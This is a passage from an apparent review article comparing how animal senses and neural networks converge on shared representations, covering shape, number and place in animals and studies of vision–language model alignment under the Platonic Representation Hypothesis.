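Cross-modal recognition is therefore evidence that the senses share an internal code, but only within one animal. It resembles stitching the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a sense in place of the early layers and the animal's choice in place of the later ones. Nobody can run this test between species, because it would require connecting one animal's senses to another's decision-making, such as a dolphin's hearing to a bee's choices.

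The experiments support only the conclusion that the two species agree on categories. The bees and the fish both distinguished a round object from an angular one. Two objects have only one distance between them, so there is no order of distances to compare, and the experiments cannot test whether the two species' similarity spaces are alike.

Two species could pass every test with the same pair of objects and still classify a third differently. Suppose researchers train bees and dolphins to tell a sphere from a cube, then offer them a cylinder. The bees might treat it as a sphere because its side is curved, and the dolphins might treat it as a cube because its flat ends return strong echoes. This example is hypothetical, but Guerrieri and colleagues used the method with honeybees and odours.

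Even the dolphin data are not enough for such a comparison. Sixteen shapes make 120 pairs, and the two experiments covered only 33 of them. More importantly, a correct choice shows only that the dolphin could tell two shapes apart. Its mistakes would show which shapes it found similar, but it made only seven in 100 trials. Easier tests reveal less about an animal's similarity space because they produce fewer mistakes from which to estimate distances.

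### Number

Studies of number are limited because most of the evidence comes from a single sense. Andreas Nieder, a neuroscientist at the University of Tübingen, and his colleagues recorded from neurons in monkeys and crows while the animals compared arrays of dots. Some neurons in both species responded most strongly to a particular number. A neuron tuned to three, for example, responded less to two or four dots and even less to one or five.

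In both species, the tuning also became broader as numbers increased, so the neurons separated two small numbers better than two large ones that differed by the same amount. The similarity therefore extends beyond categories to how the distances between numbers change along the scale. This is among the best evidence that the similarity spaces of two distantly related animals resemble each other for anything. However, animals judge many other quantities, such as length and brightness, by a similar rule, so the match may reflect a general way of coding amounts. The monkeys and crows were also both looking at dots, whereas a test across senses would compare an animal that sees three things with one that hears or feels three.

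Honeybees and several kinds of fish have learned to choose displays by the number of items on them, but researchers disagree about whether the bees respond to number itself. The problem is partly geometrical. Suppose an experimenter rewards bees for choosing four squares over two, and tries to remove the other differences between the displays:

| Display | Total area | Total length of edges |
|---|---|---|
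| Two squares with 2 cm sides | 8 cm² | 16 cm |
| Four squares with 2 cm sides | 16 cm² | 32 cm |
| Four squares with 1.41 cm sides | 8 cm² | 22.6 cm |
| Four squares with 1 cm sides | 4 cm² | 16 cm |

If all the squares are the same size, the display with four has more total area and more total edge length. If the areas are matched, that display still has more edge, and if the edge lengths are matched, it has less area. No choice of size removes both cues as long as the squares within each display are equal in size. An experimenter can mix these versions so that neither cue predicts the reward on every trial, but a bee could still do better than chance with a cue that is right most of the time. A bee that uses edge length and a crow that uses number would sort most displays the same way, and would differ only on displays designed so that edge length and number favor different choices.

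Researchers have found units tuned to particular numbers of items in artificial neural networks trained only to classify photographs, and also in networks with random weights. A layered network that combines local contrasts can evidently produce number tuning without any training. Finding the same tuning in an animal and a network is therefore weaker evidence of a shared abstraction than it appears, unless the rest of the system uses those units to decide how many things there are.

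### Places

Rats and bats both have *place cells*, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Science News' *Bats are 3-D cartographers* describes an experiment in which researchers used lightweight wireless devices to record from the brains of Egyptian fruit bats as the animals flew around a room. The bats' place cells responded to locations in three dimensions. Rats and bats are both mammals and may have inherited this system from a common ancestor.

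A code of this kind makes it easy to distinguish the three grades of sameness. In an idealised version, each cell responds most strongly at one preferred point, and its response falls off along a bell-shaped curve of width σ. If the preferred points cover the room evenly, the similarity between the activity at two places depends only on the distance *r* between them:

$$K(r) = e^{-r^2/4\sigma^2}$$

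Suppose one animal's cells have a width of 20 centimetres and another's have a width of 40. For two places 20 centimetres apart, the similarity is 0.78 in the first animal and 0.94 in the second. For places 60 centimetres apart, it is 0.11 and 0.57. No cell in one animal corresponds to any cell in the other, so they have no common internal code, but both rank every pair of places in the same order of similarity.

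Animals can therefore easily agree about space. If neural activity changes smoothly as an animal moves, the layout of the room largely determines which places the animal treats as close. This fits the view that the structure of the world drives convergence, since all moving animals live in the same space. But we learn little about the fine structure of these representations by finding place cells in one more species. Rooms where the straight-line distance between two points differs from the distance an animal must travel would be more informative. For example, an animal that has to walk around a low wall travels much farther between points on either side of it than a bat that can fly over.

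Behaviour is a more demanding test of whether different senses lead to the same map. In *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats* (2024), researchers caught wild Kuhl's pipistrelles, moved them and tracked their flights home while interfering with their vision, smell and magnetic sense. The bats could work out where they were and fly several kilometres home by echolocation alone, though they did better when they could also see. An echo reaches only a short way, so the bats must have recognised places from a series of close-range impressions, whereas a person could find the same roost by looking for a landmark from a hill.

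Some senses are better than others for building such a map. *Gnathonemus petersii* can learn to find a location from visual landmarks and then recognise those landmarks by its electric sense, although it navigates less efficiently that way. Fish trained with electrical landmarks from the start did not learn the task, probably because their electric sense does not reach far enough for them to relate one landmark to another.

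Fruit bats show a similar pattern. In *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing*, bats that began their training in the dark failed over hundreds of trials to find a perch that stayed in one place. Bats trained first in the light later did better in the dark, but they relied heavily on memory. When the researchers moved the perch by 15 centimetres in the dark, these bats landed on it in only half the trials and pointed their sonar at its new position in 5 per cent.

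In both species, vision seems to establish a layout that the short-range sense can then use. This is good evidence that one spatial code can serve two senses in the same animal, but only weak evidence that a learner with just the short-range sense would reach the same code. That second case matters most for AI systems trained on a single kind of sensor. The pipistrelles show that echoes can be enough to navigate, but these wild bats had lived with working eyes before the experiment, so it doesn't show what spatial code they would have learned from echolocation alone.

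### Sorting pictures by human labels

An animal can also learn a category that an experimenter has chosen, in which case its agreement with people may reflect the training. Scientific American's *Many Animals Can Think Abstractly* describes a study by the psychologist Jennifer Vonk in which four orangutans and a gorilla matched photographs of animals from the same biological group. For instance, an ape touched a picture of a snake and then had to choose between another reptile and a bird. After hundreds of rewarded trials, all five apes did better than chance, even with animals that looked as different as turtles and snakes.

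Chimpanzees, bears and pigeons have succeeded in other picture-sorting tests. Vonk suspects that different species solve these tasks in different ways. A pigeon that pecks correctly at pictures of trees might rely on green patches or a texture that leaves share, and no one could tell from its score alone. The apes, pigeons and people also all used sight, so these studies cannot show whether they would recognize the same category through another sense.

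### Which categories have evidence behind them

The solid object, meaning something an animal can find, avoid or return to, is the category with the widest support. Bees, fish, dolphins and bats identify objects through touch, electric fields, echoes and light, and they respond to the same things a person would point to. The bats in the corridor show that the category's boundaries still depend on the sense. Place has comparable support, and animals probably agree on the rough order of distances as well as on locations. However, most of the detailed evidence comes from mammals that can see.

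Shape is less well supported as a shared category. There is good evidence that bees and electric fish can tell a round object from an angular one through two senses, and that one dolphin could do much more. But it is still an assumption that any two of these species would group a larger set of shapes in the same way. For number, the neural evidence from monkeys and crows is strong within vision, but there is still no direct test of whether animals with different senses share a concept of "three", and bee behaviour does not yet provide one. Categories such as "reptile" have the least support as shared abstractions, because the animals learned them from people.

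This pattern doesn't decisively favour either main view. Both predict the same result for objects and places, since every animal that moves has to deal with them. They disagree about shapes, textures and quantities that several species can sense but use for different purposes. Experiments on these have mostly tested whether an animal can tell two things apart. To distinguish the views, researchers would have to present the same dozen or more objects to several species, let each species use its best sense, and compare which objects the animals confuse.

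## How much vision and language models agree

Researchers can compare similarity spaces in much more detail for neural networks than for animals, because they can directly calculate the distances between thousands or millions of items. Most of these comparisons are between models trained only on images and models trained only on text, and supporters of the two views of convergence have disagreed most directly about how to interpret the results.

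### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in vision models with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in language models. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Their agreement with vision models rose roughly linearly with how well they predicted web text. Agreement was highest for CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures and captions together, and fell after CLIP was trained further to classify images.

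Even so, the scores reached only 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption share 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 for unrelated systems. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA, which compares all the distances between items at once, and found only a very weak trend. It then switched to nearest neighbours, on the grounds that the exact similarity between a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates might not matter. The trend became clearer when it adjusted a version of CKA to count fewer neighbours. This choice is reasonable, but it means the main evidence came from a measure that ignores most of the distances. The later dispute is largely about what that measure detects.

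### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* traces this to two causes. The first is *width*, the length of the list of numbers that a model produces for each item. Suppose two models produce unrelated lists of length $d_x$ and $d_y$ for the same $n$ items. Any entry in one list will still vary slightly with any entry in the other by chance. If $C$ is the table of these chance covariances and every entry has a variance of one, the expected sum of their squares is

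$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

CKA divides this sum by the overall size of the two representations. The score expected by chance then grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of items. In a repeat of the 2024 experiment, that ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8, which gave the widest models a considerable advantage. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance score depends only on the number of neighbours and items.

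The other cause is *depth*, the number of layers, because the reported score is the highest among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

The correction for both works as follows:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and find the highest score again.
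3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose a small language model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large one has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.36. The corrected score is about 0.22 for both, so the large model's higher raw score came entirely from its size.

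*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after correction. Stronger language models therefore seemed to agree more with vision models about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

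The paper calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic version, since identical distances guarantee identical neighbours but not the reverse. The same pattern appeared between language models and video models, provided the video models were large enough.

### Searching a larger collection

If a collection of 1,024 pictures contains only one castle, the castle's nearest neighbours may be a church and a town hall. A vision model and a language model could both choose those two because no other picture is closer. With thousands of castles in the collection, each model could find a closer match, but they might not choose the same one.

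Koepke and colleagues tested whether agreement survives when the models have better options. They kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for neighbours in collections of up to a million Wikipedia pictures and then 15 million pictures from the wider web. The vision model was DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and the language model was OpenLLaMA:

| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
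|---|---|---|
| Nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |

With 15 million items in the collection, the scores are still far above chance, but the two representations agree on less than 1 per cent of neighbours. Identical representations would agree on all of them at any collection size.

Two models of the same modality kept much more of their agreement as the collection grew. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These scores count only the nearest neighbour, so they should be compared with the fall from 0.058 to 0.001, not the one from 0.135 to 0.008. Models from one family share a lot besides their modality, but DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained differently, also kept far more of their agreement than DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA did.

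Agreement between vision and language stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues always compared the nearest 1 per cent of items, however large the collection. In a collection of a million, the link between agreement and capability disappeared when they compared ten neighbours and returned when they compared 10,000. The original experiment compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent, so it had measured coarse structure. Koepke and colleagues make the same point about the neighbourhoods that survived the correction for model size, which were also ten items out of 1,024.

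The agreement scores also fell with other layers and other pairs of models as the collection of pictures grew. When Gemini, a Google model, wrote better captions for the million Wikipedia pictures, averaging 478 words each, the scores were higher at every collection size but still fell as the collection grew.

Some of the fall could still come from the measure. In a separate test, Koepke and colleagues gave each picture up to 11 captions. The language model's nearest neighbours could then include several versions of one description, or captions of pictures that were not close in the vision model, while there were no extra pictures among the vision model's possible neighbours. The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.110 to 0.008, but RSA and CKA hardly changed, so the models' overall similarity structures were still about as alike as before. The large collections had no exact duplicate captions,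 but they must still contain many pictures that a single caption would fit. The stable scores within one modality show that a large collection does not lower agreement by itself, but they are less informative about this problem because both models in such a pair receive the same input.

Koepke and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared a language model with a video model and with an audio model, using collections of up to 100,000 items. Agreement on a fixed number of neighbours fell as the collections grew, while agreement on the nearest 1 per cent remained stable. Stronger language models agreed slightly more with the video model but no more with the audio model, perhaps because the audio captions were very short.

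### Which details differ

A vision model and a language model might disagree because the caption leaves out some of what the picture shows, or because the models arrange the same information differently. To separate these explanations, Koepke and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 classes such as dog breeds and kinds of vehicle. They had Gemini describe each photograph at lengths from under 15 words to more than 1,000.

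Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. The original Wikipedia pictures gave a similar result. With longer descriptions, the corrected RSA score rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and the corrected CKA score from 0.66 to 0.82 before levelling off. These scores also show that agreement in the overall layout remains after correcting for model size. The correction mainly removed the evidence that this agreement grows with capability.

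Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is mainly a difference in organisation, because language models reading the same captions agree closely with one another about fine distinctions, as do vision models viewing the same photographs. This agreement shows that each modality carries consistent information, but the two could still carry different information. A thousand-word description of a dog still does not specify the exact curve of its back or the texture of its coat, and the later words in a long description may add little that a vision model uses. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing more decisively whether a program can reconstruct a picture from its description without loss.

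They also measured how close vision–language agreement comes to the agreement between two good vision models, which serves as a ceiling:

| What the measure compares | Vision–language agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| Main directions of variation (CKA) | 83–92% |
| Distances between class averages (RSA) | About 84% |
| Distances between photographs of the same class (RSA) | 77–85% |
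| Distances between all photographs (RSA) | 51–58% |

These shares don't quite fit Koepke and colleagues' description of the gap as largest where the structure is most fine-grained. If the models disagreed mainly about the order of photographs within a class, the third row should have the lowest share, but its share is close to the one for class averages. RSA over all photographs has the lowest share, and it is hardly affected by the order within classes. With 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in 1,000 comes from a single class.

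The models therefore seem to disagree most about how individual photographs relate to photographs of other things. Both might place dogs closer to wolves than to boats, yet differ over whether one photograph of a dog on a beach is closer to a certain boat or a certain sofa. Averaging the photographs in each class removes the quirks of individual photographs and raises agreement. The share within classes may also look high partly because the ceiling is lower there, if vision models agree less with each other about such small differences.

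A further test supports this reading. Koepke and colleagues kept only the directions along which each model's representations varied most, then gradually added the rest. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with just three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. For two vision models or two language models, it fell by at most 0.02, so the smaller directions contain distinctions shared within a modality but not across the two, rather than just noise. "Fine structure" accurately describes what differs if it means these smaller directions of variation, but not if it means the order of items within a category.

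### Small errors in captions and human preferences

Two other studies tested fine detail by altering the pictures or captions. Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, compared pictures with correct captions, unrelated captions and captions that were wrong in one detail. Their example of a difference in one detail is a brown dog chasing a red ball versus a blue one. All four of their alignment measures gave correct captions higher scores than unrelated ones, but captions with a wrong detail scored almost as high as correct ones.

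This reflects a limitation of the measures more than a fact about the models. Changing the colour of a ball in a caption hardly changes how similar that caption is to hundreds of captions about other scenes, so the table of similarities stays nearly the same. The score would barely change even if a language model represented the colour well. High alignment scores therefore cannot establish that two models agree about such details.

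*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. It measured how well a linear formula, fitted on some pairs of pictures and captions, could predict one model's representations from the other's on new pairs. Turning the pictures grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not make the predictions less accurate, but removing the objects or the background did. Scrambling the words in the captions made predictions of language from vision much less accurate.

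He and colleagues also used 1,000 text prompts, each with two computer-generated pictures and a record of which one a person had preferred. Across all the pairs of models they tested, the preferred pictures aligned better with the prompts than the rejected ones did. The researchers regard this as evidence that the models share fine distinctions that matter to people.

The evidence shows that the shared structure concerns the content of a scene more than its surface appearance. It is weaker evidence about fine structure, because a rejected picture may have left out something that was in the prompt. The method is also a less strict test than comparing distances, because a fitted linear formula can stretch some directions and shrink others to make the two models match better. It can therefore succeed even if their similarity spaces differ.

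Both groups found more agreement after averaging. In the experiments by He and colleagues, alignment improved when they averaged the representations of several captions for one picture, or of several pictures for one caption. Koepke and colleagues found more agreement between class averages than between individual photographs. Both results occur because averaging removes what is peculiar to each example.

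### Whether stronger models still agree more

The Platonic hypothesis is about a trend, so a low score today does not refute it if better models keep converging. Koepke and colleagues tested the trend on 55 language models. They fitted a straight line to the results of the 19 models from the original experiment, then used the same Wikipedia pictures to check whether the line predicted the alignment of 36 newer models.

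They judged the line by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the newer models' average score, and negative for worse predictions. On two tests of everyday language prediction, the line still had some predictive value, with an $R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, $R^2$ was negative, ranging from −0.58 to −1.75. Newer models that outperformed the best of the original ones did not align better with vision. With corrected versions of RSA and CKA, the line failed on all six tests.

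Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions were to blame. Wikipedia captions are often short and may barely describe the picture. The researchers compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several collections of 1,024 captioned pictures, and correlated alignment with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

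| Pictures and captions | Correlation between alignment and MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Short synthetic captions (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia captions (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Detailed human descriptions (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same descriptions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The link with capability was strongest for careful descriptions, and it held even after another language model had drastically shortened them. The quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Correcting for model size did not change the figure of 0.66. Alignment on the detailed descriptions also correlated at 0.73 with scores on a set of science questions, but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the world helps a language model match a vision model, but skill at arithmetic does not.

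This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that the trend has ended. A correlation over 21 models that range from weak to strong can be high even if the strongest have stopped improving. Koepke and colleagues instead tested whether a line through older models still predicted newer ones. Several of the 21 models also belong to the same families, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent models would. Both groups used open models whose internal states they could inspect, so the strongest commercial systems remain untested. The most useful next step would be to repeat Koepke and colleagues' test with detailed captions.

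Herbst and colleagues compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, the coarse range where Koepke and colleagues also found a trend. The main results from Herbst and colleagues support growing agreement about broad structure but do not show whether the finer structure is converging.

### How high a score could be

Herbst and colleagues also help answer the question Huh and colleagues left open about the score of 0.16. With clear captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. They scored higher than the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained to match pictures with captions, but lower than a newer model built to search both pictures and text. Compared with CLIP, 0.3 is not a poor score. But two models of the same modality reached about 0.5, so the difference between modalities still matters.

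The shared part is small compared with the models' full representations. On the Wikipedia pictures, Herbst and colleagues could reduce the representations to about 100 dimensions without losing much alignment, although the language models' representations originally had between 1,536 and 5,120. For most models, the alignment score stayed the same or rose slightly when they kept only 40 per cent of the variation. Much stronger compression destroyed the alignment.

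That is compatible with the peak agreement Koepke and colleagues found in three directions, because the two measures require different amounts of detail. Three directions can roughly order the distances among photographs, for example by separating animals from vehicles, but picking out the same ten neighbours from 1,024 items requires more detail. In both results, the agreement is limited to part of each representation, and most of the remaining variation is specific to one model or modality.

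### Matching without paired examples

If two similarity spaces matched closely enough, one could match pictures to words without seeing any pairs. Suppose a vision model puts a cat and a dog 1 unit apart, the cat and a truck 5 apart, and the dog and the truck 4 apart. A language model puts the unidentified words *p* and *q* 5 apart, *p* and *r* 4 apart, and *q* and *r* 1 apart. Then *p* must be the truck, *q* the cat and *r* the dog.

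In general, one looks for the pairing $\pi$ that makes the two tables of distances, $D$ and $D'$, as similar as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \left(D_{ij} - D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

Finding the right pairing soon becomes difficult as the number of items grows, because 100 items have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible pairings. Small errors in the distances also matter. If the cat and the dog were equally far from the truck, we could still use the distances to identify the truck, but not to tell the two animals apart.

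Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers reported matching of this kind between vision and language in 2025. According to Koepke and colleagues, the 2025 experiments used image collections with 100 classes each, and such methods do not scale to large, realistic collections. Matching 100 classes is still informative because it requires more than separating animals from vehicles. But it depends mainly on distances between categories, where vision and language models agree relatively well. Matching a million individual photographs with their captions in this way would be much harder.

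Jha and colleagues, also in 2025, translated representations between models without paired examples. Their method relies on *cycle consistency*, which means translating a representation into the other model's space and back should return the original. Both models process text, so the result is evidence that language models share structure with one another, not that they share it with vision models. Cycle consistency also doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because a translator that turned "cat" into "dog" and then back into "cat" would pass the test.

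Huh and colleagues suggested that a common representation could explain why translation works without paired examples. The successes so far support a common layout, at least among categories or among models of text, but they don't require the layouts to match in every detail.

### What both sides accept, and the animal pattern

Researchers on both sides now accept that separately trained vision and language models share far more structure than chance would produce, and that two models of the same modality share even more. They also agree that poor captions lower the scores and that the number of neighbours has to be judged against the size of the collection. Koepke and colleagues accept that the coarse structure is shared, and Huh and colleagues never claimed that present models match completely. The two sides still disagree about whether better models and fuller descriptions would eventually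 make the finer structure match too.

This result resembles the animal evidence, in which species often share broad groupings but differ in detail. The resemblance is only approximate because the two kinds of evidence have different gaps. Many of the animal experiments across senses compared only two shapes, whereas researchers have measured how far apart networks place every pair among thousands of items. But every language model, unlike animals, learns from descriptions that people wrote, often from the same web that supplied the pictures.

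Vision and language models may also differ for more than one reason. A caption that leaves something out is like people's blindness to ultraviolet. The difference in organisation that Koepke and colleagues propose is more like the different weights that finches and people gave to pitch. If the models differ mainly in such weights, stretching one model's space by different amounts in different directions should remove much of the gap. The linear formulas that He and colleagues fitted can do this, which may be one reason they found more agreement than studies that compare distances without such an adjustment.

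## Models trained on other sensors and on non-human data

A photograph and its caption are a poor stand-in for how a bee and a bat would each sense a flower, because people produced both the photograph and the caption. Researchers have also compared networks that learned from sounds, 3D shapes, telescope data and molecular structures. Some have built artificial data in which they control how much two inputs have in common.

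### Controlling what two inputs share

In Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, each artificial "sensor" receives a list of numbers. Some of the numbers, $x_r$, reach both sensors, while $x_{u_1}$ reaches only the first and $x_{u_2}$ only the second:

$$x_1 = [x_r, x_{u_1}], \qquad x_2 = \phi([x_r, x_{u_2}])$$

The function $\phi$ scrambles the second input without losing any information, and more layers of scrambling make the two inputs look less alike. One network learned to predict a label from $x_1$, and another learned to predict the same label from $x_2$. The label always depended on the same total number of features, but the researchers varied how many were unique to one sensor. For example, a label that depends on six features could use six shared features, or two shared features and four unique ones.

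The networks' highest CKA score fell as unique features replaced shared ones. Scrambling was a smaller obstacle. When the label depended mostly on shared features, agreement rose as networks gained layers beyond the number in the scrambling function. Extra layers still improved predictions when the label depended mostly on unique features, but they no longer reliably raised agreement. A capable learner can apparently overcome a difference in signal format, such as echoes instead of light, more easily than a difference in which features matter.

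Both sensors received all the shared features in every version of the experiment, and only the label changed. The networks became less similar because the task stopped rewarding the shared features. This result fits Bosch and colleagues' emphasis on goals at least as well as it fits the limit on similarity that Huh and colleagues expect when learners receive different information. Huh and colleagues could answer that each network had a single task, and that a network with many tasks would have to keep the shared features too.

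Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also damaged the Wikipedia pictures and captions from the original vision–language experiment, replacing pixels with noise and deleting characters. Agreement between DINOv2 and the language models fell as the damage increased. With a quarter of the data damaged, language models that predicted text better no longer tended to agree more with DINOv2. This is weaker evidence about shared information, because a model that learned from clean text may handle a misspelt caption badly even if a person could still read it.

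Their last test used real recordings. When networks identified digits from pictures or speech, agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.94 for vision and 0.97 for sound. When networks judged emotion, sentiment, humour or sarcasm in four collections of videos, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53. Digits are an easy case because both networks learn the same ten labels, and any network that sorts digits well will group the threes together. Sarcasm is harder because it often depends on the combination of face and voice, as *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) points out, so neither network has all the relevant information.

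### Sound and the choice of what to ignore

Koepke and colleagues tested only one audio model. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 text models with 15 audio models on two collections of captioned recordings, and with vision models on two collections of captioned pictures. It traced agreement to a training method called augmentation. A program alters each item in ways that should not change its content, such as cropping a picture or rephrasing a sentence. The network then learns to give each item and its altered copy similar vectors, for example through contrastive learning.

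This training discards whatever the alterations change. If a vision network learns to ignore framing and a text network learns to ignore wording, what remains in both is more likely to be the content they share. The paper proves a version of this for CKA with a kernel that emphasises short distances. Each network's training loss corresponds to an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, which shrinks towards 0 as the loss falls, and

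$$\text{CKA} \geq \cos(\theta_X + \theta_Y)$$

The two networks must score at least 0.94 if both angles are 10 degrees, but the formula guarantees nothing if both are 45 degrees. A second theorem sets an upper limit on agreement when either network has a high loss, however good the other one is.

To test this on existing models, the researchers measured how well each text model recognised rephrased sentences as equivalent. The table gives the rank correlation between three properties of the 24 text models and their agreement with audio or vision models:

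| Property of the text model | Sounds (Clotho) | Sounds (AudioCaps) | Photographs (COCO) | Pictures (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Amount of training text | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Low loss on rephrased sentences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Text models that are insensitive to wording agree better with both audio and vision models. The correlations between agreement and model size are near zero, partly because the comparison mixes models trained in different ways. Models trained with augmentation reach high agreement with few parameters, while those trained to predict the next word are often much larger and agree less, so size could still matter within one family.

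A controlled experiment supports the causal claim. Mashiah and colleagues trained one vision network and one text network to minimise the loss, and another of each to maximise it. Agreement rose only between the two networks that minimised the loss, and fell to about chance for every other pairing.

The theorems assume that the alterations remove what is peculiar to one modality and keep at least some of what both modalities share. People choose alterations with this in mind. They mirror photographs and rephrase text because they consider left and right, or the choice of words, unimportant to what the item is about. Training a vision network to ignore colour would push it towards agreement with touch, while training it to ignore shape would push it away. Part of the agreement between sound, text and vision may therefore come from human decisions about what to ignore, which is the kind of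 overlapping constraint that Bosch and colleagues describe.

### Touch and 3D shape

Many touch networks cannot provide an independent test of shared representations because their training creates the agreement. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026) describes a common method in which a touch network learns to reproduce the vectors of an already trained vision or language network. It also warns that this may discard information about force and slip, which a robot needs to handle objects. Sparsh, a system described in *TacGen* (2026), would be a better candidate because it learns from unlabeled touch data.

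The sensors are also a problem, because Sparsh uses devices that take images of their contact with an object. *TouchBench* (2026) distinguishes these devices from gloves and arrays that measure pressure. A network that processes images of contact has more in common with a vision network than a hand has with an eye, so a pressure sensor would make a stricter comparison.

There is independent evidence from 3D shape. A point cloud records the positions of points on an object's surface, so it is closer than a photograph to what a dolphin gets from echolocation or a hand gets from touch. *Escaping Plato's Cave: Towards the Alignment of 3D and Text Latent Spaces* (Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) used captioned shapes to compare text models with three networks trained only on point clouds. The highest CKA score was 0.12, from a pairing with the text half of CLIP, which was trained alongside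 images. One of the three networks scored 0.04 with RoBERTa, a model trained only on text. The paper cites scores of about 0.30 to 0.48 between vision and language models from Huh and colleagues. The two sets of scores come from different items and are not corrected for model width, so the size of the gap is approximate.

The researchers then looked for a smaller part of each representation that the two might share. Using 30,000 known pairs of shapes and captions, they found 50 directions in each space along which the paired representations varied together, and fitted a linear translation between them. They tested the translation by matching 500 other shapes to their captions, where guessing would get 0.2 per cent right. For PointBERT, one of the 3D networks, and RoBERTa, accuracy rose from 7.8 per cent with a translation between the full spaces to 23.2 per cent with the 50 directions.

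Objects also had different neighbours in the network's full similarity space than in the shared directions. In the full space, a model of a computer chip lay near other stacks of squares, while in the shared directions, a sheep lay near other animals. The network had evidently learned something about kinds of object, but it arranged objects mainly by geometry.

Point clouds seem to carry enough information for much closer agreement with text than these low scores show. OpenShape, a 3D network trained to match CLIP, reached 55.2 per cent with RoBERTa by the same method, even though RoBERTa was not used in its training. Networks that learn from shape alone are under little pressure to organise that information as text does. Training quality may also affect the scores, since 3D research has no settled designs or training methods, and the simplest of the three networks did about as well as the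 more complex ones. A defender of the Platonic view could reasonably say that these networks are still too weak to have converged.

### Telescopes

Telescopes can record the same object in different ways without a person having to describe it. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared optical images from the Subaru telescope with infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, optical images from another survey, and spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength. They used eleven families of networks, most of which had been trained on everyday pictures or text and hardly any galaxy data.

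The researchers first tested how well a linear formula could predict three properties of a galaxy from each network's vectors: its stellar mass, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates distance. Networks whose vectors predicted these properties better also shared more neighbours between Subaru images and each of the other sources, after correction for chance. CKA showed no such trend for images and only a borderline one for spectra. Because a spectrum and a picture share almost no low-level patterns, the researchers attribute the agreement to the galaxies themselves.

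In the image comparisons, a single network processed the pictures from both telescopes, which is more like one animal looking through two pairs of goggles than two animals with different eyes. The comparison with spectra matters most because the spectra had a separate network, Specformer. Borrell and colleagues state that Specformer had never processed an image, but they also list its training as "contrastive", a method researchers often use to match two modalities. If its training had paired spectra with images, the agreement would be much less surprising.

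The scores also cannot show which pair of instruments agrees best, because the researchers always compared ten neighbours, regardless of the size of the collection. Ten is 0.6 per cent of the 1,670 galaxies with infrared images, 0.05 per cent of the 18,600 with spectra, and 0.01 per cent of the 102,000 in the other optical survey. As with photographs and captions, a fixed number of neighbours tests finer structure in a larger collection.

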